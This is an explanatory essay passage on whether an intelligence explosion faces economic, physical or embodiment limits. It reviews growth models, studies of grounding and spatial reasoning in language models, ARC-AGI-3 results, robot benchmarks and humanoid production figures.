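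Erdil and Besiroglu allow α to be below 1 if new ideas make up the difference. They use an estimate from other economists that productivity rises with the 0.32 power of research. On that estimate, doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate more than doubles output if α exceeds 0.68, because α + 0.32 is then greater than 1. The Foundation for American Innovation expects that, without a major technological breakthrough, the 0.32 figure would fall towards zero as AI workers multiplied, because each extra worker would add less.

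The exact value of α matters less than the term "knife edge" suggests. Suppose reinvestment would at first expand capital by 0.7 a year and wear would reduce it by 0.1, with technology and all other inputs fixed. Solving the equation for different values of α gives:

| α | Time for output to grow tenfold | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 years | None |
| 0.9 | 5 years | About 40 million times the starting level |
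| 0.7 | 11 years | About 94 times |
| 0.5 | Never | 7 times |

An α just below 1 rules out endless growth but still allows enormous finite growth, so the sceptics' case requires an α well below 1. Land and ore are reasons to expect a lower α, because reinvestment cannot create more of them. How much they lower it depends on how heavily output relies on such inputs and how easily producers can use less of them.

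Davidson and colleagues also weaken the objection that explosive growth depends on a single value. In their model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive whenever these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to recent AI trends, which may not continue.

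The Foundation for American Innovation also argues that increasing returns in one business may not lead to increasing returns across an economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits and become more productive, but eventually its customers will want hamburgers, and better ideas for making pizza may not help make those. The Foundation expects AI to bring a series of S-shaped curves, which together would produce a fast but temporary rise in growth.

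However, the essay is about national income. The Foundation says that "an intelligence explosion is coming" and expects it to speed up science and technology. It doubts only that the economy could keep growing by 30 per cent a year. Weak demand for pizza or cars would do little to stop an AI company from using its chips to design a better model.

### A limit that exists and a limit that binds early

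If, beyond some point, each small gain in an AI's intelligence took ten times as much power, exponential improvement would break down. But AI could still far exceed people before then unless that point were close to human ability, and an eventual slowdown doesn't show that it is.

The logistic equation shows how much the height of the ceiling matters. Suppose AI starts at human level and would double in ability every year if there were no ceiling. A hundredfold rise would then take 6.6 years. With a ceiling at 1,000 times human ability it would take 6.8 years, and with a ceiling at 110 times it would take about 10. A ceiling at 50 times would make a hundredfold rise impossible, though AI could still become dozens of times as capable as people.

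*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect a peak. In a closed system, complexity rises and then falls as the system approaches equilibrium. This does not tell us when the peak will come, and Earth is not a closed system in this sense, since it receives energy from the sun and radiates heat into space.

Growth can end before it reaches a physical limit. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which it became infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad is right that projecting the old trend would have been a mistake, but growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, not because the planet had run out of food or space.

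The human brain is a poor guide to how much intelligence physics allows, though a sceptic could argue that the ceiling is close to human ability because nobody has seen a mind much more capable than the best human ones. The brain evolved to help animals survive and reproduce, using slow cells and whatever food they could find. It runs on about 20 watts, so twenty years of growing up and learning take about 3.5 megawatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in four months.

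The brain's design had to be found only once, so each new mind doesn't require the millions of years and vast amount of energy that evolution took to find it. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and is easy to copy. The brain therefore shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little energy, but not that much greater intelligence is.

Even if no AI could think better than the best human, an AI might think faster. A system that ran 1,000 times as fast would do almost three years of thinking in a day. Slow experiments might remove much of that advantage, but the limit would then be the experiments, not intelligence.

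To show that a physical limit binds early, a sceptic would have to establish that:

- some particular input runs short, given how much of it each further improvement in AI requires;
- better algorithms, substitutes or recycling cannot reduce that requirement quickly enough;
- supply cannot expand in time, which might mean two years for the software route or twenty for the route through factories;
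- the shortage begins before AI has far surpassed people.

Advocates also have yet to establish whether present returns to research would last during an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues list among the open questions how large the return is when research inputs and AI ability are not growing at steady rates. Tadepalli expresses his conditions as ratios of observable growth rates, so new data could show whether AI is approaching the threshold. Much of that data would have to come from inside AI companies, and Chan and colleagues make visibility into the automation of AI research their first priority.

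## Do systems without bodies reach a ceiling?

The embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence needs a body, can be tested. It predicts that AI systems without bodies will eventually stop improving at reasoning, causal understanding or discovery, even in tasks that do not involve handling objects, however much data and computing power their developers add.

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) quotes several critics who expected language models to hit such a limit. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence, because it cannot connect its words to the world. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning called the common sense of these models "skin deep". In the quoted passages, neither pair names a score at which progress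 would stop, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

A low test score is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because the next model may do better. If a model scores high, that rules out a low ceiling on that task but not on others. Many leading models now learn from images as well as text, so their successes can show that AI doesn't need a robot body, but not that text alone is enough.

### Grounding without a body

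Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a program can have grounding without embodiment, which they define as "spatial presence in the physical world".

They take five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties that together satisfy all of them. Then they ask whether each property requires a body:

- Motivation: an agent has to rank some states of its environment above others, and the ranking must come from something outside its symbols. Animals rank states by what helps them survive, but Ma and Narayanan regard survival as one very difficult goal among many possible ones.
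- Prediction: this requires neither a body nor grounding, since language models learn to predict text from its statistical patterns.
- Causal understanding: an agent must act and see what changes. Its environment needs consistent rules, but it can be digital.
- Learning from experience: an agent needs feedback about which states are good, and a method for reaching better ones. Programs have learned to beat people at chess and Go in this way.

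Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, uses files as memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions and carries out its instructions, such as passing a website's bot check, but contributes no ideas. If the goal is to earn a set sum by a deadline, the agent could sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns and focus on whatever pays best. They claim an optimal version could complete arbitrarily complex tasks as well as the human could.

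The example does not settle the dispute, because a supporter of embodiment would deny that anyone could build the optimal version without first giving it a body. The agent also has the use of a human body whenever it asks. The example is therefore a realistic picture of how an AI without robots would work, but a poor test of whether a mind could manage with no access to the physical world. Ma and Narayanan accept that different definitions of intelligence could lead to different conclusions.

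They also answer the objection that computers are bodies too, replying that the same program gives the same result on different hardware. They answer the claim that digital signals leave out too much of reality by citing the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. Under this theorem, a recorder loses nothing if it samples a signal at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. People hear up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so a little over 40,000 samples a second can capture everything audible. This is a good answer for sound, but the practical difficulty with touch and movement is that hardly anyone has collected the samples.

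Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition in general. They think a system could learn about gravity from video, but extremely inefficiently. They also expect AI to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. On their view, a body only speeds up most other kinds of thinking.

### Thinking without senses

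Chalmers asks whether a "pure thinker", a being that had never been able to sense anything, could think. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to one, a man created floating in the air who could neither see nor feel his own limbs but would still know that he existed. Chalmers starts with arithmetic, where it seems conceivable that a pure thinker could judge that one plus one is two and even prove that there are infinitely many primes. He finds nothing in philosophy or cognitive science that rules this out.

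Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red" or "painful", and perhaps not "walking" or space as people experience it, although it could describe all of them mathematically. Language would expand what it could think about. Most people who think about Barack Obama have never met him, but they can think about him because the words they have read or heard trace back to him. Chalmers argues that the same kind of chain could connect a language model to the world.

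Chalmers acknowledges that his argument is far from conclusive, and what people can conceive is a poor guide to what engineers can build. He also considers the possibility that human thought has a hidden essence that depends on sensing, in which case a philosopher might say that an AI was "schminking" rather than thinking. He replies that an AI that schminked would be on a par with a human who thinks.

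Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking about other subjects. The versions of GPT-4 with and without image input usually got the same or very similar results on standardised tests such as law exams. He expects a powerful text model to do as well as one that also takes images, provided it receives the same information in words. The data version of the embodiment argument could still hold, because people had to use their eyes to gather that information first.

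### What models know about touch and movement

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick, describes how to test whether grounding matters by comparing the concepts of a grounded system with those of an ungrounded one. If researchers find no measurable difference, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question they are studying.

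Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people with four language models. They used two surveys in which people had rated thousands of words, and asked the models to rate about 4,442 of the same words under matching instructions. Some questions were about qualities such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Others asked how much people experience it by smell, or through actions of the foot or torso. People disagree with one another too, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed among themselves. The table counts the questions on which they found no sign that a model did worse:

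| Kind of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, imageability and similar | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models did worst where the embodiment hypothesis predicts they would, but GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 without a body. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most on questions closely connected with vision. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in its improvement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the research, reported that the correlation with human ratings of visual experience rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

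Images may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Gemini also learned from images, but it matched people on none of the sensory questions. All four models are now several generations old.

*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) suggests that much of the gap comes from missing data. Further training on a limited number of human ratings, without any images, narrowed it substantially. Training on Dutch ratings also improved predictions for English words. The gains were small for taste and smell, where human ratings vary too little for a model to learn much from them. The gap does not look like a permanent ceiling, since modest extra training reduced it, though a model might learn to imitate the ratings without learning much else about the senses.

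Language models also respond differently from people to abstract words. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four categories and compared the pattern for each word with that of people's answers. The best model's patterns had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and larger models did not reliably do better.

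When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words directly for qualities such as emotion, colour and movement, the best correlation rose to about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. The models evidently contain much of the information but do not retrieve it as people do. This is evidence that they process abstract words differently from people, but it does not show a ceiling on their ability, because nobody has shown that making discoveries requires human-like associations.

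### Space, distance and point of view

Spatial reasoning is a more serious weakness. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), models answered questions about scenes, viewpoints and navigation, some in words and some by producing images. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), they watched a video and answered questions about the place it showed. The best models scored far below people:

| Test | Best model | Model's score | Human score |
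|---|---|---|---|
| *Show, Don't Tell*, answers in words | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 87.8 |
| *Show, Don't Tell*, answers as images | GPT Image 2 | 54.5 | 87.8 |
| *OVO-S-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 92.2 |

Random guessing would score 31.3 on the video test, so Gemini closed slightly less than half the gap between guessing and human performance. Of the 38 systems tested, 32 did worst on questions that required a mental map of the place that doesn't depend on where the viewer is standing.

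*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Astra answered 71.8 per cent of 500 spatial questions correctly, 12 fewer questions than the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It got more than 90 per cent right on depth, height and relative position, but only 27 per cent on distance, compared with Gemini's 33 per cent. AI improved greatly at mathematics and programming between these two models, so the ability to judge distance evidently doesn't improve automatically with other skills. This is good evidence for the data version of the embodiment argument.

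Tests that use only written descriptions are harder to interpret. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described 100 simulated homes to 13 models, many of them small or old. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 per cent of the English questions about simple facts, but only about 23 per cent of those that required imagining another viewpoint. *SpatialText* (2026) also found that models could retrieve stated facts but failed when they had to change perspective, often falling back on familiar associations.

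*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes errors in physical reasoning to the models' lack of grounding in the physical world. A small trial with people casts doubt on that explanation. Pan and colleagues gave viewpoint questions in the same written form to native speakers of eight languages, who answered none correctly. Since people with bodies failed too, the failure may come from having to hold a whole room in memory while reading, though the trial is no basis for ranking people against models. Asking DeepSeek to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 percentage points, but it lowered a small Qwen model's score by 16. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) also found that explicit reasoning helped significantly.

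Weak spatial judgement matters a great deal for a robot but less for research at a computer. A chip designer does not estimate distances by eye. An AI that misjudges distances in a photograph can still run a program that calculates them from coordinates.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence against a general ceiling on reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problems. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The model had learned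 from mathematics written by people, but nobody had found a proof of the conjecture that it could have copied.

These results are not evidence about physical intuition. They also do little to weaken Tan and Jaiswal's position, which already allowed for successes of this kind.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is more relevant to causal understanding. It consists of turn-based games that have no instructions, use no language and require no outside knowledge. A player has to explore, work out the aim, discover what each action does and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

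That comparison makes the gap look bigger than it was, because the scores measure efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes twice as many actions as that player to finish a level scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent.

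Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September Astra received two very different scores, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports side by side. They come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it remembers:

| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
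| Standard | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Most of the difference seems to come from memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Similar settings had earlier raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, but either score can be used to consider whether systems without bodies reach a ceiling, because neither harness gives the model a body.

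Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. These results support Ma and Narayanan's claim that an agent can learn about cause and effect by acting in a digital environment. They are much weaker evidence about the physical world, where events don't wait for the agent's next move and objects slip, bend and break.

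The skill may also not be very general. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra is newer still, so it may also have been trained on similar puzzles.

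Open-ended research is harder than any of these tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two attempts in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. These failures point to a limit on present systems, which could slow an intelligence explosion. But the lack of a body is unlikely to be the cause, because the work takes place entirely on computers.

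### Whether discovery needs a laboratory

A defender of embodiment can accept all of this and still point out that, in much of science, new knowledge about nature requires physical experiments. But this means an AI needs access to experiments, which it can have without a body. A human technician could run them for it, just as Ma and Narayanan's imaginary agent asks a human to act for it.

The need for experiments also varies by subject. Mathematicians need none, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Software researchers need many, but they run them on computers. Biologists and materials scientists have to do physical experiments, such as growing cells or heating powders. Even in these fields, old measurements can yield new knowledge. Programs trained on protein structures that laboratories spent decades determining can now predict the shapes of proteins nobody has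 measured.

Suppose a biology project takes 12 months, four for thinking and eight for experiments. An AI that did the thinking instantly would finish in eight months, only 1.5 times as fast. If it also needed only a quarter as many experiments because it chose them better, it would finish in two months, or six times as fast. How much AI speeds up laboratory science may therefore depend more on how well it chooses experiments than on how fast it thinks.

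Robots already do some laboratory work. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, using the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones. It found a catalyst mixture about six times as active as those it started with, though people had chosen the problem and the ingredients. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists argued that the automated analysis had misidentified products and that none of the compounds was really new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders without much trouble, and the dispute was about interpreting the measurements, which doesn't require a body.

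In fields that need physical experiments, such as chip technology, more robots would let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but some experiments would take just as long. More robots would not make cells grow faster or shorten a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

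## Can robots do the physical work yet?

The laboratory robots at Liverpool and Berkeley worked in rooms that people had arranged for them, with samples and instruments in known places. To replace the people who build factories, mines and power stations, robots would have to handle unfamiliar objects in untidy places for hours at a time. The best systems of 2026 can learn a single short task well, but they fail at most tasks they have not practised.

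### How robots learn

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Newer robots may run a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motion. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings that pair a robot's camera images with the movements that followed. Given an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster", the model processes the latest images and produces a target position for each joint. The motors move, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. For the Franka, an arm common in research labs, each action is a list of eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper.

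Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator may move a second arm that the robot copies, or wear a virtual-reality headset. Teleoperation gives the model exactly the data it needs, but recording an hour of it takes a person and a robot at least an hour.

Video of people at work is cheaper. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) describes two companies that rely on it. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, uses first-person video of everyday activities. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. But video doesn't record how hard a person's fingers press, and a robot's hand differs from a human one.

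Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything, but realistic simulations of complicated tasks are hard to build. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* predicts that simulated worlds will help more with planning and coarse movements than with fine motor control.

As Spiegel pointed out, recordings of physical actions are scarce. Trial and error is also more expensive for robots than for language models, because a robot's failed attempts can break things. Google once built an "arm farm", where robots attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed it.

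More data seems to help. When one group of developers increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of real robot activity, success rates rose steadily and showed no sign of levelling off. A hundred operators could record 20,000 hours in five 40-hour weeks, so developers could partly fix the shortage by spending more. It may be harder to record enough different objects, places and mistakes.

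### Results from independent tests

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested five VLA models and three general-purpose AI models on real robots in September and October 2026. The tests took place at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. In each of 5,699 comparisons, an evaluator made up a task using the objects at hand, and two systems attempted it one after the other on the same robot. The evaluator didn't know which systems they were.

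None of the systems had trained on these particular tasks, and none completed more than 13 per cent of the tasks in any of six categories, such as stacking, opening things and handling soft materials. Together, the systems completed 31 per cent of the tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but only 0.4 per cent of those rated 9 or 10. On average, the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got further through a task than the specialist VLA robot models they were compared with, by more than a tenth of the task.

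Practice made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues chose five tasks for each of four robots and gave every VLA model 100 demonstrations per task, then let it try each task 25 times:

| Robot | Best model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84% |
| A pair of YAM arms | π0.5 | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a small humanoid | None | 0% |

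These are favourable conditions, because the demonstrations came from the same robot in the same place as the test. The models' skills were also uneven. With the Franka arm, one model opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in a holder. Another never opened the drawer but put the marker in the holder in 88 per cent of attempts.

Even a 94 per cent success rate is low for a factory. If a job has ten such steps and any failure spoils it, a robot with that success rate at each step would finish the job only 54 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would finish 99 per cent of the time.

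*RoboChallenge* (2025) also compares models, using 30 tasks for robot arms. *DM0* (2026) reports a success rate of 62 per cent for a model trained separately for each task, but only 37 per cent for a single version that had to do all of them. A single version of π0.5 scored 18 per cent across all the tasks. Dexmal, which developed DM0, is also represented on the committee that runs RoboChallenge, so these results are less independent than those of Nguyen and colleagues. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 34 per cent on 11 of the tasks, compared with 13 per cent for π0.5.

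A robot's success depends on the material it handles as well as the model that controls it. *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026) lists the best success rate for each kind of skill: 85 per cent for simple picking, 40 per cent for tasks that depend on a sequence of steps and 13 per cent for soft objects.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on eight robot set-ups, with written guidance but no demonstrations. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts with one arm and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search tasks with a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

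Astra was also extremely slow. One attempt to make a humanoid pick up an object and drop it somewhere else took more than an hour, and Astra spent about 90 per cent of that time deliberating. Simulations pause while the model deliberates, and the team could raise success rates in them by allowing up to ten times as many steps. Real robots could tolerate fewer retries because their hardware heated up. One hand reached 62 °C after repeated grasps, and another robot's torso overheated.

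Long tasks remained hard even in simulation. Of the 12 simulated benchmarks, Astra did worst on long navigation and on BEHAVIOR, a Stanford set of household activities. Small mistakes accumulate over many steps. In one activity, the robot was holding a jar, which tilted during the next movement and fell to the floor. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks systems by the share of sub-goals they complete, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a robot can complete a whole activity.

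Companies report much better performance. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, mentions a robot at the battery maker CATL that fits connectors with more than 99 per cent accuracy and has replaced manual labour at that step. It also mentions Figure's claim that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators stepping in. Both claims are compatible with the independent results, because each concerns one repeated task that the company could prepare for. Companies also choose which tasks to publicise, and neither claim shows how well the robots would do a different job.

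### Is touch missing, or control?

Brooks thinks humanoid developers are collecting the wrong data. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge datasets, but engineers first converted the raw signals into a form that kept the important information. They could do this because people had spent a long time working out how to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. No comparable technology exists for touch.

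A human hand also has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After her fingertips were numbed with anaesthetic, she dropped matches and took about four times as long. Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose the next movement directly from what they sense, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

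Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but his argument rests on evidence that others can check. Some of that evidence counts against him. The woman did light the match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. A robot that worked all 168 hours of a week instead of 40 could make up for being four times slower.

Binder thinks robots lacked adequate control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion. Simple machines can do skilled work when humans control them. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder also expects factories to need less dexterity once engineers design them for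 machines. For example, a robot with a drill built into its arm doesn't have to grip the drill and squeeze a trigger.

The humanoid tests by Nguyen and colleagues support Binder. Human operators with a virtual-reality headset recorded 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks on the G1, but no AI model could then complete any of them on the same kind of robot. Evidently the controller, rather than the hardware, was the obstacle in those tasks. *DM0* also reports near-perfect results at plugging in a network cable, so a model that relies on cameras doesn't seem bound to fail at inserting plugs. Better use of cameras can sometimes make up for a lack of touch. When Astra couldn't see the mouth of a vase, it moved a robot's free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth, and then inserted a flower.

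But researchers chose those tasks knowing what the robots could physically do. Human operators also struggle to control many fingers at once, and Brooks quotes an estimate that current demonstrations are accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. Robot hands are often weak. According to Inference Magazine, one advanced five-fingered hand can carry 4 kilograms, while an average man can lift 20 with each hand. Recent robot hands have between 17 and 94 touch sensors. The magazine infers that perfect software on existing hardware would let robots do some useful jobs but not all human work.

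A reader of that article replied that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. An AI produced by an intelligence explosion should do at least as well, so robotics would become no harder than building good remote-controlled machines. This is a strong reply for anyone who already expects superintelligence. It also implies that AI could reach superintelligence without robots and solve much of robotics afterwards.

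Better robot hands would still take physical research. An AI can propose a new artificial skin, but somebody has to test whether it survives a month of hard use. Brooks is writing about humanoids that take over existing jobs, while Binder expects many robots to work in places built for them. A redesigned factory could therefore become largely automatic before any robot can do everything a human hand can.

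### Production, prices and promises

Humanoids are still a very small part of the robot industry. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), a trade body, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million. Even so, factories worldwide have only 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees. South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066, or roughly one for every nine workers.

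Counts of humanoids depend on the definition:

- The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). It left out consumer and military models.
- The research firm Omdia expected total shipments of about 13,000 for the year, as TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports. The Chinese makers AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH led with 5,168, 4,200 and 1,000.
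- Unitree itself claimed more than 5,500, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. That is almost a third more than Omdia's figure.

Few of these robots were replacing factory workers. Entertainment and commercial performances accounted for the largest share of shipments, according to the research firm IDC, cited by CGTN. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many humanoids had gone to research institutions and to companies that wanted them to generate training data. Carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants.

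Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, about seven times Omdia's total for 2025, and 1.2 million by 2030. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said its Optimus robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. At Tesla's reported target price of $20,000, that would mean selling 1.5 billion robots. Tesla was not among Omdia's three largest suppliers in 2025, so by Omdia's count it shipped no more than UBTECH's 1,000. That count may not include robots a company keeps for its own use.

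Some humanoids are already cheap. Binder puts the price of the child-sized G1 at about $13,500. Kommersant, however, cites estimates from April 2025 that humanoids cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, to produce. The machines behind these figures probably differ greatly in size, strength and sensors. Although the G1 is cheap, Nguyen and colleagues found no model that could complete their tasks with it.

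Ordinary industrial robots are a better guide to mass-production prices. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the market value of industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 each. Binder's assumption of $30,000 for a mass-produced humanoid therefore looks reasonable for the hardware, though nobody can yet buy a controller that would make it as useful as a worker.

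### How physical tasks could limit growth

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that things people find easy, such as seeing, walking and grasping, often take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics and logic. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what this could mean for economic growth. He starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AGI can eventually do every essential task, given enough computing. The amount of a task that gets done is:

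X = L + Q/α

L is human labour, Q is the computing devoted to the task, and α is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of human labour. Bara makes α much larger for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, and infinite for some essential physical tasks that no machine can do. He then combines cognitive work, X_c, and physical work, X_p, into total output:

Y = A X_c^(1−β) X_p^β

A is productivity, and β is the weight of physical work. If machines cannot replace people in essential physical work, X_p depends on the number of workers, while X_c keeps growing with the supply of computing. When better tools make those workers more productive, output grows at the rate:

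g_Y = (1 − β)g_Q + β(g_L + g_T)

Here g_Q, g_L and g_T are the growth rates of computing, the workforce and productivity per worker. If β is one half, computing grows at 20% a year, and the workforce and its productivity stay constant, then output grows at 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. The need for physical work halves the growth rate but doesn't stop growth, and workers receive half of all income however large the economy becomes.

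That result holds only if cognitive work can make up for some of the shortage of physical work. If the two were complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, a fixed amount of physical work would cap output, just as better blueprints cannot replace all the bricks a building needs. On the other hand, Bara assumes that some tasks have infinite cost but doesn't derive this from physics. Human brains already do those tasks, so a machine should be able to do them at a finite cost.

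Bara also gives an example with finite costs, in which AI can take over all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92. These dates are not a useful forecast. The example sets the world's computing at 10²² calculations a year, but elsewhere he uses about the same number for global capacity in FLOPS, which normally means calculations per second. A year contains about 30 million seconds, and correcting for this would shorten the 92 years for physical work to about six. The example also covers only about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing more people would take more computing.

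Binder replies that workers displaced by machines can move to the tasks that are hard to automate. If 100 workers divide their time equally among 20 tasks, all of which are necessary for each unit of output, each task gets five workers' worth of labour. If machines then take over 19 of the tasks and everyone moves to the last one, that task gets the labour of 100 workers instead of five, so output can rise 20-fold before labour limits it again.

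More generally, if people still have to do a share f of the work, and a fraction m of the displaced workers can move to it, the limit is:

maximum output / original output = [f + m(1 − f)] / f

| Work that people still do | Limit if all displaced workers move | Limit if half move |
|---|---|---|
| One task in 2 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| One task in 5 | 5 times | 3 times |
| One task in 20 | 20 times | 10.5 times |

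If no workers can move to the remaining task, output cannot rise, however many machines do the other 19. An office worker can learn to carry materials on a building site within days, but not to repair the machines in a chip factory. The limit also assumes that equipment for the automated tasks expands 20-fold. Binder expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks before output reaches the limit. That is plausible if the tasks are merely awkward, but less so if they require a new kind of robot hand.

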